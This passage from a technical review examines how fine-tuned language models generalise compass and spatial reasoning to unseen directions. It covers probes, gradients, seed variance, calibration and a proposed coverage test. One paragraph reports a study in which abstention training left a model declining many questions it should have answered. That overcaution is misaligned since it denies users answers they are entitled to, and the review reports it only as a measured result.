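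Paths longer than the 20-step maximum in training were much harder for the models, even on the training map. To find out why the models failed, Tong and colleagues split each of these paths into two parts of familiar length.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, if both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

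Most of the decline occurred on paths whose parts the model could solve. In a sample of errors on paths of 40 to 50 steps, only 6% involved an impossible move, while in nearly half the model failed to reach the destination. The model had evidently learned the local connections but could not keep a long path heading towards its destination.

#### What helped?

Training on more pairs of points worked better than training on more paths for each pair. With the same small budget, one path per pair gave 94% accuracy on the other maps, compared with 82% for up to 32 paths per pair. Covering more of the training map also helped. When training used only 4% of the map's points, accuracy never exceeded 29%, however many pairs it drew from them.

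Adding paths of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, greatly improved accuracy at 30 steps, to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 and 24 steps helped little. However, once training includes paths of 34 steps, accuracy at 30 steps no longer shows whether the model can handle paths longer than those it trained on.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct path, made long training runs more stable but never beat the best ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing the shortest of ten generated paths raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell steeply as paths grew longer.

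### A map or a list of pairs?

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, state the two possibilities mathematically. If Φ(u) is the vector for place u, a list scores the link between u and v as

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where the vectors are arbitrary labels and W records which pairs occurred together. A map scores it as Φ(u) · Φ(v), so the positions of the vectors carry the information. Places that never occurred together can then still be close.

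Their test uses a network laid out like roads leading out of a town square, each passing through several villages and never meeting another road. The model memorises which villages are neighbours. For 75% of the roads, it is also trained to name the first village when given the last, but not the steps in between. It is then tested on the other roads. A model that had stored only a list of neighbours would have to work back village by village, without writing down the steps. Transformers trained from scratch named the first village with up to 100% accuracy, on networks of up to 50,000 points. The vectors for villages on the same road had moved close together, even in models trained only on neighbours.

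This kind of map shows which places are close, but not the direction from one to another. The dot product Φ(u) · Φ(v) is the same in either order, whereas swapping the places turns "north of" into "south of". Kim and colleagues describe a structure that could represent direction, in which each relation has its own matrix and transposing that matrix gives the inverse relation.

The studies seem to disagree about whether training produces a map, but they gave their models different information.

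| Study | Were the facts also stated in reverse? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | not the tested ones | almost no reverse questions correct |
| Xia and colleagues | yes, for training pairs | small errors on unseen pairs; rough routes to places absent from route training |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | yes, on large networks | up to 100% on unseen roads |
| Tong and colleagues | probably, since random walks can cross a connection either way | over 90% on other maps, but 53% on paths of 31–40 steps |

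Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that they had to include reverse links on large networks to avoid the reversal curse. Pairwise training can therefore produce a rough but usable map when it covers the places densely and states relations both ways. A language model fine-tuned on facts stated in only one order is more likely to learn a list of separate facts.

None of the map studies left a compass direction out of the training data, but this would be easy to do with Xia and colleagues' city. A researcher could remove every sentence in which the second place lies north-east of the first, but keep the same pairs in the opposite order, where the answer is south-west. The training data would still include every place and the information needed for every answer. To answer "north-east", the model would have to reverse a relation it had learned and give a direction it had never been trained to give.

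## What inside a model lets it handle an absent direction?

Researchers explain a language model's spatial answers in two main ways. One is that the model matches patterns in the sentence to answers. Andreakis and colleagues take this view of small models, which they call linguistic parsers with no continuous map of the world. They infer this from errors in model answers and did not examine the internal workings.

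In the other account, the model has an internal representation of space. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that if a model encodes spatial relations as combinations of a few basic directions, it can interpret a new spatial expression by adding vectors. Such a model would already be able to represent north-east as north plus east, even if the fine-tuning data never mentioned north-east.

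### What does each account predict?

Saying that a model relies on pattern matching predicts little unless we specify the patterns. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrow definition based on equivalent phrases. Two phrases are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changed the answer in the training data. A learner that relies only on such swaps can answer a new question if one or more swaps turn it into a training question. For example, if a lake and a park always called for the same answer in training, the learner could answer an unseen question about a park from the matching question about a lake.

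This kind of learner can never correctly give a held-out answer, because a valid swap keeps the answer the same and no training question has that answer.

A looser kind of pattern has a slot for the direction, such as "for an island, repeat the word before 'shore'". This rule would work even for a word that never occurred in fine-tuning. The predictions therefore differ:

| Held out | Swapping equivalent phrases | Rules with a slot | Spatial representation |
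|---|---|---|---|
| combination | right if an equivalent question remains | right | right |
| answer | wrong | right for islands; lakes require knowing the opposite | right |
| word | wrong | right for islands; lakes require knowing the opposite | right, if fine-tuning connects the word's representation to the task |

Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial two-step tasks with 50 symbols and random rules. On questions that no chain of swaps could reach, accuracy stayed at about one in 50, the chance rate, however long training lasted. But random rules have no other structure for a model to use, whereas compass directions have opposites and sums. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that models can also generalise in other ways, such as by using a task's algebraic properties.

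### What does training do to an answer that is never correct?

The last layer of a language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The model converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Fine-tuning normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct token. The gradient of this loss on each logit is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k,

where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. If "north" is never correct, its y is always 0, so every training question pushes its logit down.

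Suppose there are four possible answers, all with a logit of zero and a probability of 25%. A batch contains one question whose answer is south, one whose answer is east and one whose answer is west. With a step size of 0.4, and logits that are the same for every question, one update has this effect:

| Answer | Sum of gradients | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 | −0.3 | 18.3% |
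| south, east or west | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 | +0.1 | 27.2% |

The push weakens as "north" becomes less probable. A model that already answers its training questions confidently will hardly push it down any further.

In a real model, the logits depend on the question. The last layer computes z_k = w_k · h, where w_k is a list of weights for token k and h is the model's internal state for that question. Ignoring changes to earlier layers, training on a question with state h changes the logit of "north" on another question, with state h′, by

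−η p_north (h · h′),

where η is the step size. The sign depends on how similar the two states are.

Now suppose the state is the vector of the correct direction. The state is (0, −1) when the answer is south and (0, 1) when it is north. The dot product of these vectors is −1, so learning not to say "north" when the state points south makes "north" more probable when the state points north. The east and west questions have no effect on this probability, because their vectors are at right angles to north.

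If all the weights start at zero, the same update now raises the probability of "north" from 25% to 27.2% on a north question. The probabilities of "east" and "west" rise equally, so the three remain tied. Any link between "north" and its vector left over from pretraining would break the tie.

If the model represents directions in this way, thousands of updates need not suppress an answer that is missing from the training data. This would help explain how the model in Experiment 5 could give an answer that fine-tuning had never rewarded.

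#### Names made from shared pieces

Hyphenated names complicate this arithmetic. Suppose the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "north-east" into "north", "-" and "east". If north is the missing answer, "north" is still the correct first token for the 1,440 questions whose answers are north-east or north-west, so training raises its logit on those questions. But no training answer stops after "north", so the model's typical error should be to continue to "north-east" or "north-west".

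If north-east is the missing answer, every piece of it still occurs in correct answers, but only "west" follows "north-" in them, so we would expect the model to answer "north-west". The five "unicycling" errors had this form, but they are weak evidence for the explanation. That model had trained on north-east as an answer, and it may have copied "north-west" from the question, where it was the last direction.

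If each name is a single token, none of this applies and north-east behaves like any other missing answer. Replications of the compass experiments should therefore report how the tokeniser splits each name, along with the model's wrong answers.

### Reading directions from a model's activations

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from these numbers, such as the position of an object. Researchers fit it by choosing the weights W that minimise

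‖Y − AW‖²,

where A contains the activations and Y the true positions. They leave the language model unchanged and test the probe on new sentences. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

To test whether a model uses particular activations to handle an absent direction, researchers change them. They may add a vector to the activations (steering), replace them with activations from another sentence (patching), or remove part of them (ablation). If the answer changes as expected, the altered activations probably matter.

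#### Opposites and sums

Tehenan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They used 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because a probe could succeed by detecting the relation word in the sentence.

The geometry is more informative. If "below" is the negative of "above", reversing one vector should give the other, with an angle of 0° between them. If "above left" is the sum of "above" and "left", its vector should point the same way as that sum. These are the angles in layer 24, the deepest layer tested:

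| Comparison | Full activations | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| above and reversed below | 63° | 12° |
| left and reversed right | 15° | 5° |
| in front and reversed behind | 84° | 6° |
| combined relation and sum, two dimensions (average of 4) | 67° | 6° |
| combined relation and sum, three dimensions (average of 12) | 70° | 20° |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most, so the tidy geometry occupies a small part of the activations. Most relations look much less tidy in the rest. The sums might also reflect shared words rather than spatial structure, because the combined relations have labels such as "diag. above and right" and the sentences may have contained both simple words.

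To test causation, Tehenan and colleagues added a relation's vector to the activations just before the model named an object's direction. In 100 attempts per relation, the model gave the intended answer every time for above, below and left, 79 times for right, 62 for in front and five for behind. The overall success rate was 74.3%.

The study suggests that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse. The intervention also came so late that it may only have made a particular word more likely. A stricter test would edit the model's activations to put the cup above the table, then ask the model where the table is relative to the cup. The study did not include compass words or leave out any of the six relations, so it supports the idea behind the representation account but does not test it on an absent direction.

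#### The same layout in different words

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) made it harder for a probe to rely on individual words. They gave descriptions of small layouts to Llama 3.1 8B, with the sentences in random order. Each relation could be phrased either way round, as "the ball is left of the plane" or "the plane is right of the ball".

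The probe tests for a geometry in which the distance between two objects' vectors shows whether the objects are neighbours and the direction between them shows how the objects are related. Its predictions clearly matched the true structure on layouts it had not been fitted to, but not in a network with random weights. Rewording the relations reduced the match modestly, and renaming the objects reduced it much more.

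This suggests that the model's representation of "left of" is not tied to one phrase. Of the tests in these studies, this is the closest to one with a held-out word, although the wordings were new only to the probe. The match was weaker in layouts with more objects. It was also weaker in smaller models, so a model with one billion weights may represent "left of" less reliably than these larger ones.

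### Does the model use what a probe can find?

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The tasks were to combine relations between objects, track a heading through several turns, and find a position after a series of moves. The table gives results for the instruction-following versions in English. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

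| Task | Qwen, best R² | Qwen, accuracy | Llama, best R² | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relations between objects | 0.37 | 49% | 0.38 | 4% |
| heading after turns | −0.01 | 28% | −0.01 | 2% |
| position after moves | 0.40 | 62% | 0.39 | 2% |

The probes recovered about as much information from Llama as from Qwen, yet Llama answered almost nothing correctly. Its scores are so low that it probably had trouble with the answer format.

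The interventions show that Qwen did use some of the information. When An and colleagues patched its middle layers with activations for a different position, its answers shifted towards that position. Removing the most spatial features lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing other features made almost no difference.

An and colleagues report a larger drop, of 29%, for headings. The drop must be relative, since accuracy on headings was never above 28%. Because they describe that accuracy as near chance, the drop is poor evidence that the model was tracking its heading.

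Spatial information was easiest to decode in the middle layers and faded towards the final ones. An and colleagues conclude that the models integrate it only weakly into their answers. That may be right, but the information could also fade because a model no longer needs the position once it has used it to choose an answer.

A probe can succeed while the model fails. Suppose a model stores the side of the lake in one activation and the walker's heading in another, and its last layer uses only the heading. A probe could recover the side perfectly, but every answer would depend on the heading. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's yes-or-no answers to the same questions, and also finds that models can encode which of two events causes the other but fail to express it.

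### When should unseen combinations work?

Mathematical results help specify what kind of representation would be enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) considers inputs with two parts, each with n possible values. It assumes that the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per part, and that the part vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions. It then proves that training on two combinations per value is enough for a linear classifier to recognise the parts of every unseen combination.

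The reason is that known combinations determine the missing ones. For example,

v(north-east, island) = v(north-east, lake) + v(north, island) − v(north, lake).

The result covers held-out combinations but not held-out words, which have no vector to put on the right-hand side.

Real networks don't automatically meet the condition. Uselis and colleagues trained image models on different shares of the possible combinations. With a moderate share, a probe fitted on all combinations could identify every part, but the models were only 60–80% accurate on unseen combinations. They passed 90% on most datasets only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations. Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations helped little.

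A later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proves a partial converse. Suppose a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy generalises from every permitted training set, and gives the same probabilities whichever of those sets it is trained on. Then each input's representation must be the sum of its part vectors, and the vectors for different parts must vary at right angles to each other. These conditions are strict, and the experiments are again on image models.

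#### Why adding is not enough for shores

To answer a compass question, a model must recognise "north-east" and "island" and also combine them, and the correct rule multiplies the side by +1 or −1. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* why this could be difficult. They study kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and train only the output, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Under this assumption, a kernel model can only sum one value for each part when given an unseen combination of two parts.

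Take the north–south coordinate of the answer, with north as +1. In training, the north shore of a lake gives −1, the south shore of a lake gives +1, and the south shore of an island gives −1. A purely additive model would calculate the north shore of an island as

−1 + (−1) − (+1) = −3,

which points south, exactly the wrong way.

Gemma did better than this in Experiment 5, answering every lake and island question correctly even though holding out north as an answer removes two of these four combinations rather than one. Its pretrained features probably already related north to south, a relation that the theorem's assumption about similarity rules out.

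#### New combinations that change nothing

Some apparent successes need no composition. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings, such as sorting letters and keeping only the vowels. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to handle new sequences, but they succeeded mainly on those with the same overall effect as a training sequence. When the researchers removed these equivalents, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

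Turning round in a compass question is an operation of this kind, so a model that correctly ignores it gives no evidence that it can combine two operations to get a new result.

### Which account fits the evidence?

The success with a missing answer is evidence against pattern matching, as Chang and colleagues narrowly define it. A spatial representation would explain the success, but so would a list of opposites memorised in pretraining and a rule for when to use it. Telling these explanations apart would require looking inside the fine-tuned model, which no one has done.

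The failure in Experiment 11 fits pattern matching better. On island questions, the model copied the heading instead of the shore word. A perfect internal compass would not have prevented this error. The "unicycling" errors also fit pattern matching, since a verb isn't part of the geometry.

The two accounts are compatible. A model may represent directions well and still use a shallow rule to decide which direction matters. It may also locate a target but be unable to produce the required output. This seems true of the gSCAN networks, which tended to end in the right row or column.

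A probe could help locate the failure in Experiment 11. A researcher could fit it to read the side from the fine-tuned model's activations on the training questions, then apply it to the questions the model got wrong. If the probe still read the side correctly, the activations encoded the side but the model failed to use it. If the probe failed, the researcher could fit another on some of the test questions to check whether the side was missing or just encoded differently for the new words.

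## What does a high test score say about untested directions?

The compass model built by Andreakis and colleagues answered all 5,760 COSIT-CD questions correctly after training on their final dataset. Anyone who wants to put such a model in a robot needs to know how often it will fail on untested questions. There is a precise statistical bound on that failure rate, but a compass benchmark doesn't meet the conditions for using it.

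### From zero errors to an error rate

Suppose a model gets each question wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no errors in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 5,760 questions, it gives an upper limit of 0.052% with 95% confidence, or about one error in 1,900 questions.

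The limit applies only to new questions drawn from the same source in the same way. COSIT-CD already contains every combination its program can produce, so there is nothing to estimate for those questions. The test could not have included a question about a harbour or a north-north-east shore, so the rule gives no limit for such questions.

One could still treat the benchmark as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. But the questions come in groups of 60 wordings of one spatial problem, and a model that solves a problem in one wording will usually solve it in the others. A standard correction from survey statistics replaces n with an effective number of questions,

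n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the group size, here 60, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of questions | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,760 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 835 | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 189 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 96 | 3.1% |

A perfect score contains no errors from which to estimate ρ, but the errors of less successful models give some idea of it. The five "unicycling" errors, all on one problem, correspond to a ρ of about 0.07. Cohn and Blackwell found that GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, which corresponds to a ρ of 1. In that case even 96 is too high, because whole templates succeed or fail together. Six independent templates without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

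### Equal scores, different models

A model trained only on lake questions could learn to always reverse the side or to reverse it only for lakes. Both rules score 100% on new lake questions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training source. They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour a wrong rule, in which every run should fail in much the same way. When training is underspecified, changing only the random seed can change which questions the model gets wrong.

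The classic demonstration with language models is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples. In one test, the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

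| Study | Runs with different seeds | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 fine-tunings of BERT | 83.6–84.8% | 0.0–66.2% on swapped subject and object |
| D'Amour and colleagues | 50 trainings of an image classifier | 75.9% (standard deviation 0.1 points) | 19.7% (2.4 points) on pixelated images |
| Yang and Park | 278 pretrainings of a small transformer | median 89% | 7–50% on mixed groups of cities |

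Someone who had trained a single BERT could have reported anything from complete failure to modest success on the swapped sentences. The compass experiments each used one seed, so their results might also have been different with another. But the BERT copies behaved consistently on most other kinds of sentence, so results don't always depend heavily on the seed.

Some of the variation between runs is also noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of such questions. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the runs.

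#### Newer evidence

Work on more recent models mostly confirms that seeds matter, with some encouraging exceptions. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write short programs that transform grids, for example by rotating and then recolouring them. They trained it seven times on a mixture that included 100 two-step programs. Six runs solved an average of 18.3% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. The average across all seven was 16.4%, so the seventh must have solved only about 5%. An ordinary check of validation loss was enough to identify the bad run. Results varied less between seeds when the mixture included 150 or more two-step programs.

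Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. They found a similar split when they reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions, though that split was largely between runs that learned the multiple-choice format and runs that didn't. An average score of 50% could therefore mean that every run scores about 50%, or that half the runs score near 100% and the rest near 0%.

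*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model the size of the compass model (one billion weights) on the same data produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed.

Pretraining often looks much steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training across 50 runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights, apart from some outliers. Consistent pretraining doesn't guarantee similar results after fine-tuning. Yang and Park's 278 networks all finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, and only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that later generalised best.

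Yang and Park traced the difference to the networks' internal maps. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates to the networks' internal layers, and accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they supplied shuffled coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

### When does in-distribution accuracy predict the rest?

There is good evidence that a model's score on familiar data can predict its score on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 image models on both. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but very predictably. When the shifted data were new photographs of the same kinds of object, a straight line relating the two scores explained over 99% of the variation between models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98%. Changing a model's size or length of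 training moved it along the same line.

The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

Even if such a line existed for compass questions, it would be little help in judging the fine-tuned models. All four scored exactly 100% on COSIT-CD, so we can't rank them by score. Miller and colleagues also rescaled accuracy before fitting their lines, and 100% lies at infinity on their scale. Fitting a line would also require first testing other models on the new kind of question.

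Wrong training labels can even reverse the usual pattern, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), image models trained on data with many wrong labels and a misleading cue did worse on shifted data as their in-distribution accuracy rose. In one dataset, stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. A program computes the COSIT-CD answers, so wrong labels shouldn't be a problem there, but they could be in directions collected from people, who sometimes confuse east and west.

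For language models, success on one unfamiliar test also does not reliably predict success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% in-distribution, 86.0% on one of the other datasets and 49.7%, or chance, on another. They then tested whether models that did better on one dataset than their in-distribution scores predicted also did so on another. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model. The compass results fit this well, since the fine-tuned model handled unfamiliar verbs perfectly but did badly in the experiment meant to withhold direction words.

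Large and small models with the same in-distribution score can also generalise differently. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), fine-tuning almost eliminated the advantage of larger models on familiar psychology experiments, reducing it to 0.014 and 0.026 on the study's scale in two comparisons. On held-out experiments, the advantage was still 0.104 and 0.172. If a small and a large compass model both score 100%, the large one is probably the safer choice for unfamiliar questions. But choosing between designs by their in-distribution scores can favour the one that generalises worse, as it would have with the two transformers that Qiu and colleagues tested on held-out relations.

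Yang and Park made in-distribution accuracy more informative by penalising changes to the pretrained representation during fine-tuning. A network with a poor representation could then no longer rebuild it to fit the training questions. With the penalty, in-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 across networks, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Nobody seems to have tried this with compass questions.

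### Does confidence fall when the answer is wrong?

A robot could stop and ask about unfamiliar directions if its model became less confident on them. Andreakis and colleagues describe a model as "confidently" applying a wrong shortcut, but they don't measure its confidence, and there seem to be no published measurements of confidence on held-out directions.

A model that relies on a shortcut may remain confident when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If it has learned to reverse the side, it can apply that rule to an island as easily as to a lake, so the probability of its answer need not fall. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) makes the general point that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail when there is a strong shortcut, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer.

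AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is useless. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), Apple's on-device language model scored 0.47 on factual questions. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and 67.9% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. Gemma and Llama models of similar size scored 0.47 and 0.52. These scores are based on confidence ratings the models generated as text. The probabilities the models assign to the eight directions might work better and would be easy to record.

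A model's confidence doesn't always match its accuracy less closely on new data. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.195 on the original datasets and 0.121 on a new one. However, the new questions were easier (the model's accuracy was 78%, up from 62%), and easier questions narrow the gap for any overconfident model. A held-out direction is more likely to lower accuracy and widen the gap.

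The reliability of a model's confidence can depend on the random seed used in fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models for detecting eye disease that differed only in this seed. Their confidence was about equally reliable on images from four familiar types of camera, but one model's was clearly more reliable than the other's on a fifth type that was absent from training.

#### Could a model learn to decline?

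*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions, such as those with missing information. Larger models weren't better at declining to answer, and training for reasoning made models worse at it even as their accuracy on other questions rose. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) confirms this by comparing reasoning models with their ordinary instruction-following versions.

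Fine-tuning a model to abstain works, but it also makes the model decline many questions it should answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), it raised a three-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the questions it should have answered. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same as before.

These tests differ somewhat from the compass problem, where a question about a north-east shore has a correct answer that the model may not have learned. The COSIT-CD instruction also allows only the eight directions as replies. Adding "unknown" to the list wouldn't be enough, since it would then be another answer missing from the training data. The training data would need some questions where "unknown" is correct, such as one that never mentions which shore the person is on.

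### A coverage check

Neither the score nor the model's stated confidence is a reliable guide, so it makes sense to test the gaps directly. Suppose a robot must handle eight sides, three relations (lake, island and road) and three kinds of wording (the COSIT-CD templates, paraphrases by someone outside the project, and descriptions by users). There are then 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 cells to test. If the model trains only on template wording, its training data covers at most 24 of them.

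The tester then withholds whole cells from those 24. This is one possible selection:

| Side | Lake | Island | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | *withheld* | trained | trained |
| north-east | trained | *withheld* | trained |
| east | trained | trained | *withheld* |
| the other five | trained | trained | trained |

Every side, relation and answer still occurs in training, so only the combinations are held out. Moving the selection one step round the compass each time covers all 24 cells in eight rounds, and five seeds per round makes 40 training runs. In the compass study, training on 107,520 questions took about 47 hours. At that speed, each run of 2,520 questions would take just over an hour, and all 40 would take about two days on one consumer graphics card.

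For each cell, the tester should report every run, or at least the worst one, along with the mean. If 23 cells score 100% and one scores zero, the mean is still 95.8%. If five seeds all succeed, the failure rate across training runs could still be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that limit below 10%. Trying more than one pretrained model would also help, because Yang and Park's results depended so much on pretraining.

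When cells are small, the worst cell's low score can be due to chance. If each of 24 cells has ten independent questions and the true accuracy is 95% everywhere, about two cells will score 80% or less by chance. D'Amour and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the accuracy of skin-disease models across skin types. They shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce, and found that chance easily explained the variation for the smallest group.

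Changing one thing at a time within a question is also useful. Replacing "walking" with "unicycling" should not change the answer, while replacing the lake with an island should reverse it. Such pairs can reveal that a model depends on an irrelevant word even when its average score for the cell is high. Recording the probability of each answer would show whether the model's confidence drops in the withheld cells. If it does, the robot could use low confidence as a signal to ask for help.

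The check covers only the listed cells. It wouldn't include a peninsula or a north-north-east shore unless someone thought of them, and adding all ten verbs and six person forms would increase the number of cells from 72 to 4,320. A coarser grid could easily miss a failure as narrow as the "unicycling" errors. A cell withheld from fine-tuning may still have appeared in the pretraining data. A model can also pass by accident. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may do well on unfamiliar data because of assumptions that nobody has identified, and fail when those no longer hold.

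The average error over cells can also differ from the error rate in use. If a robot works on an island, its errors on lakes hardly matter, so each cell should be weighted by how often its questions come up. The scores on withheld cells also come from models trained without those cells. A developer who then trains the final model on all 24 cells should get better results on them, but the earlier failures are still the best available warning about combinations missing from the training data.
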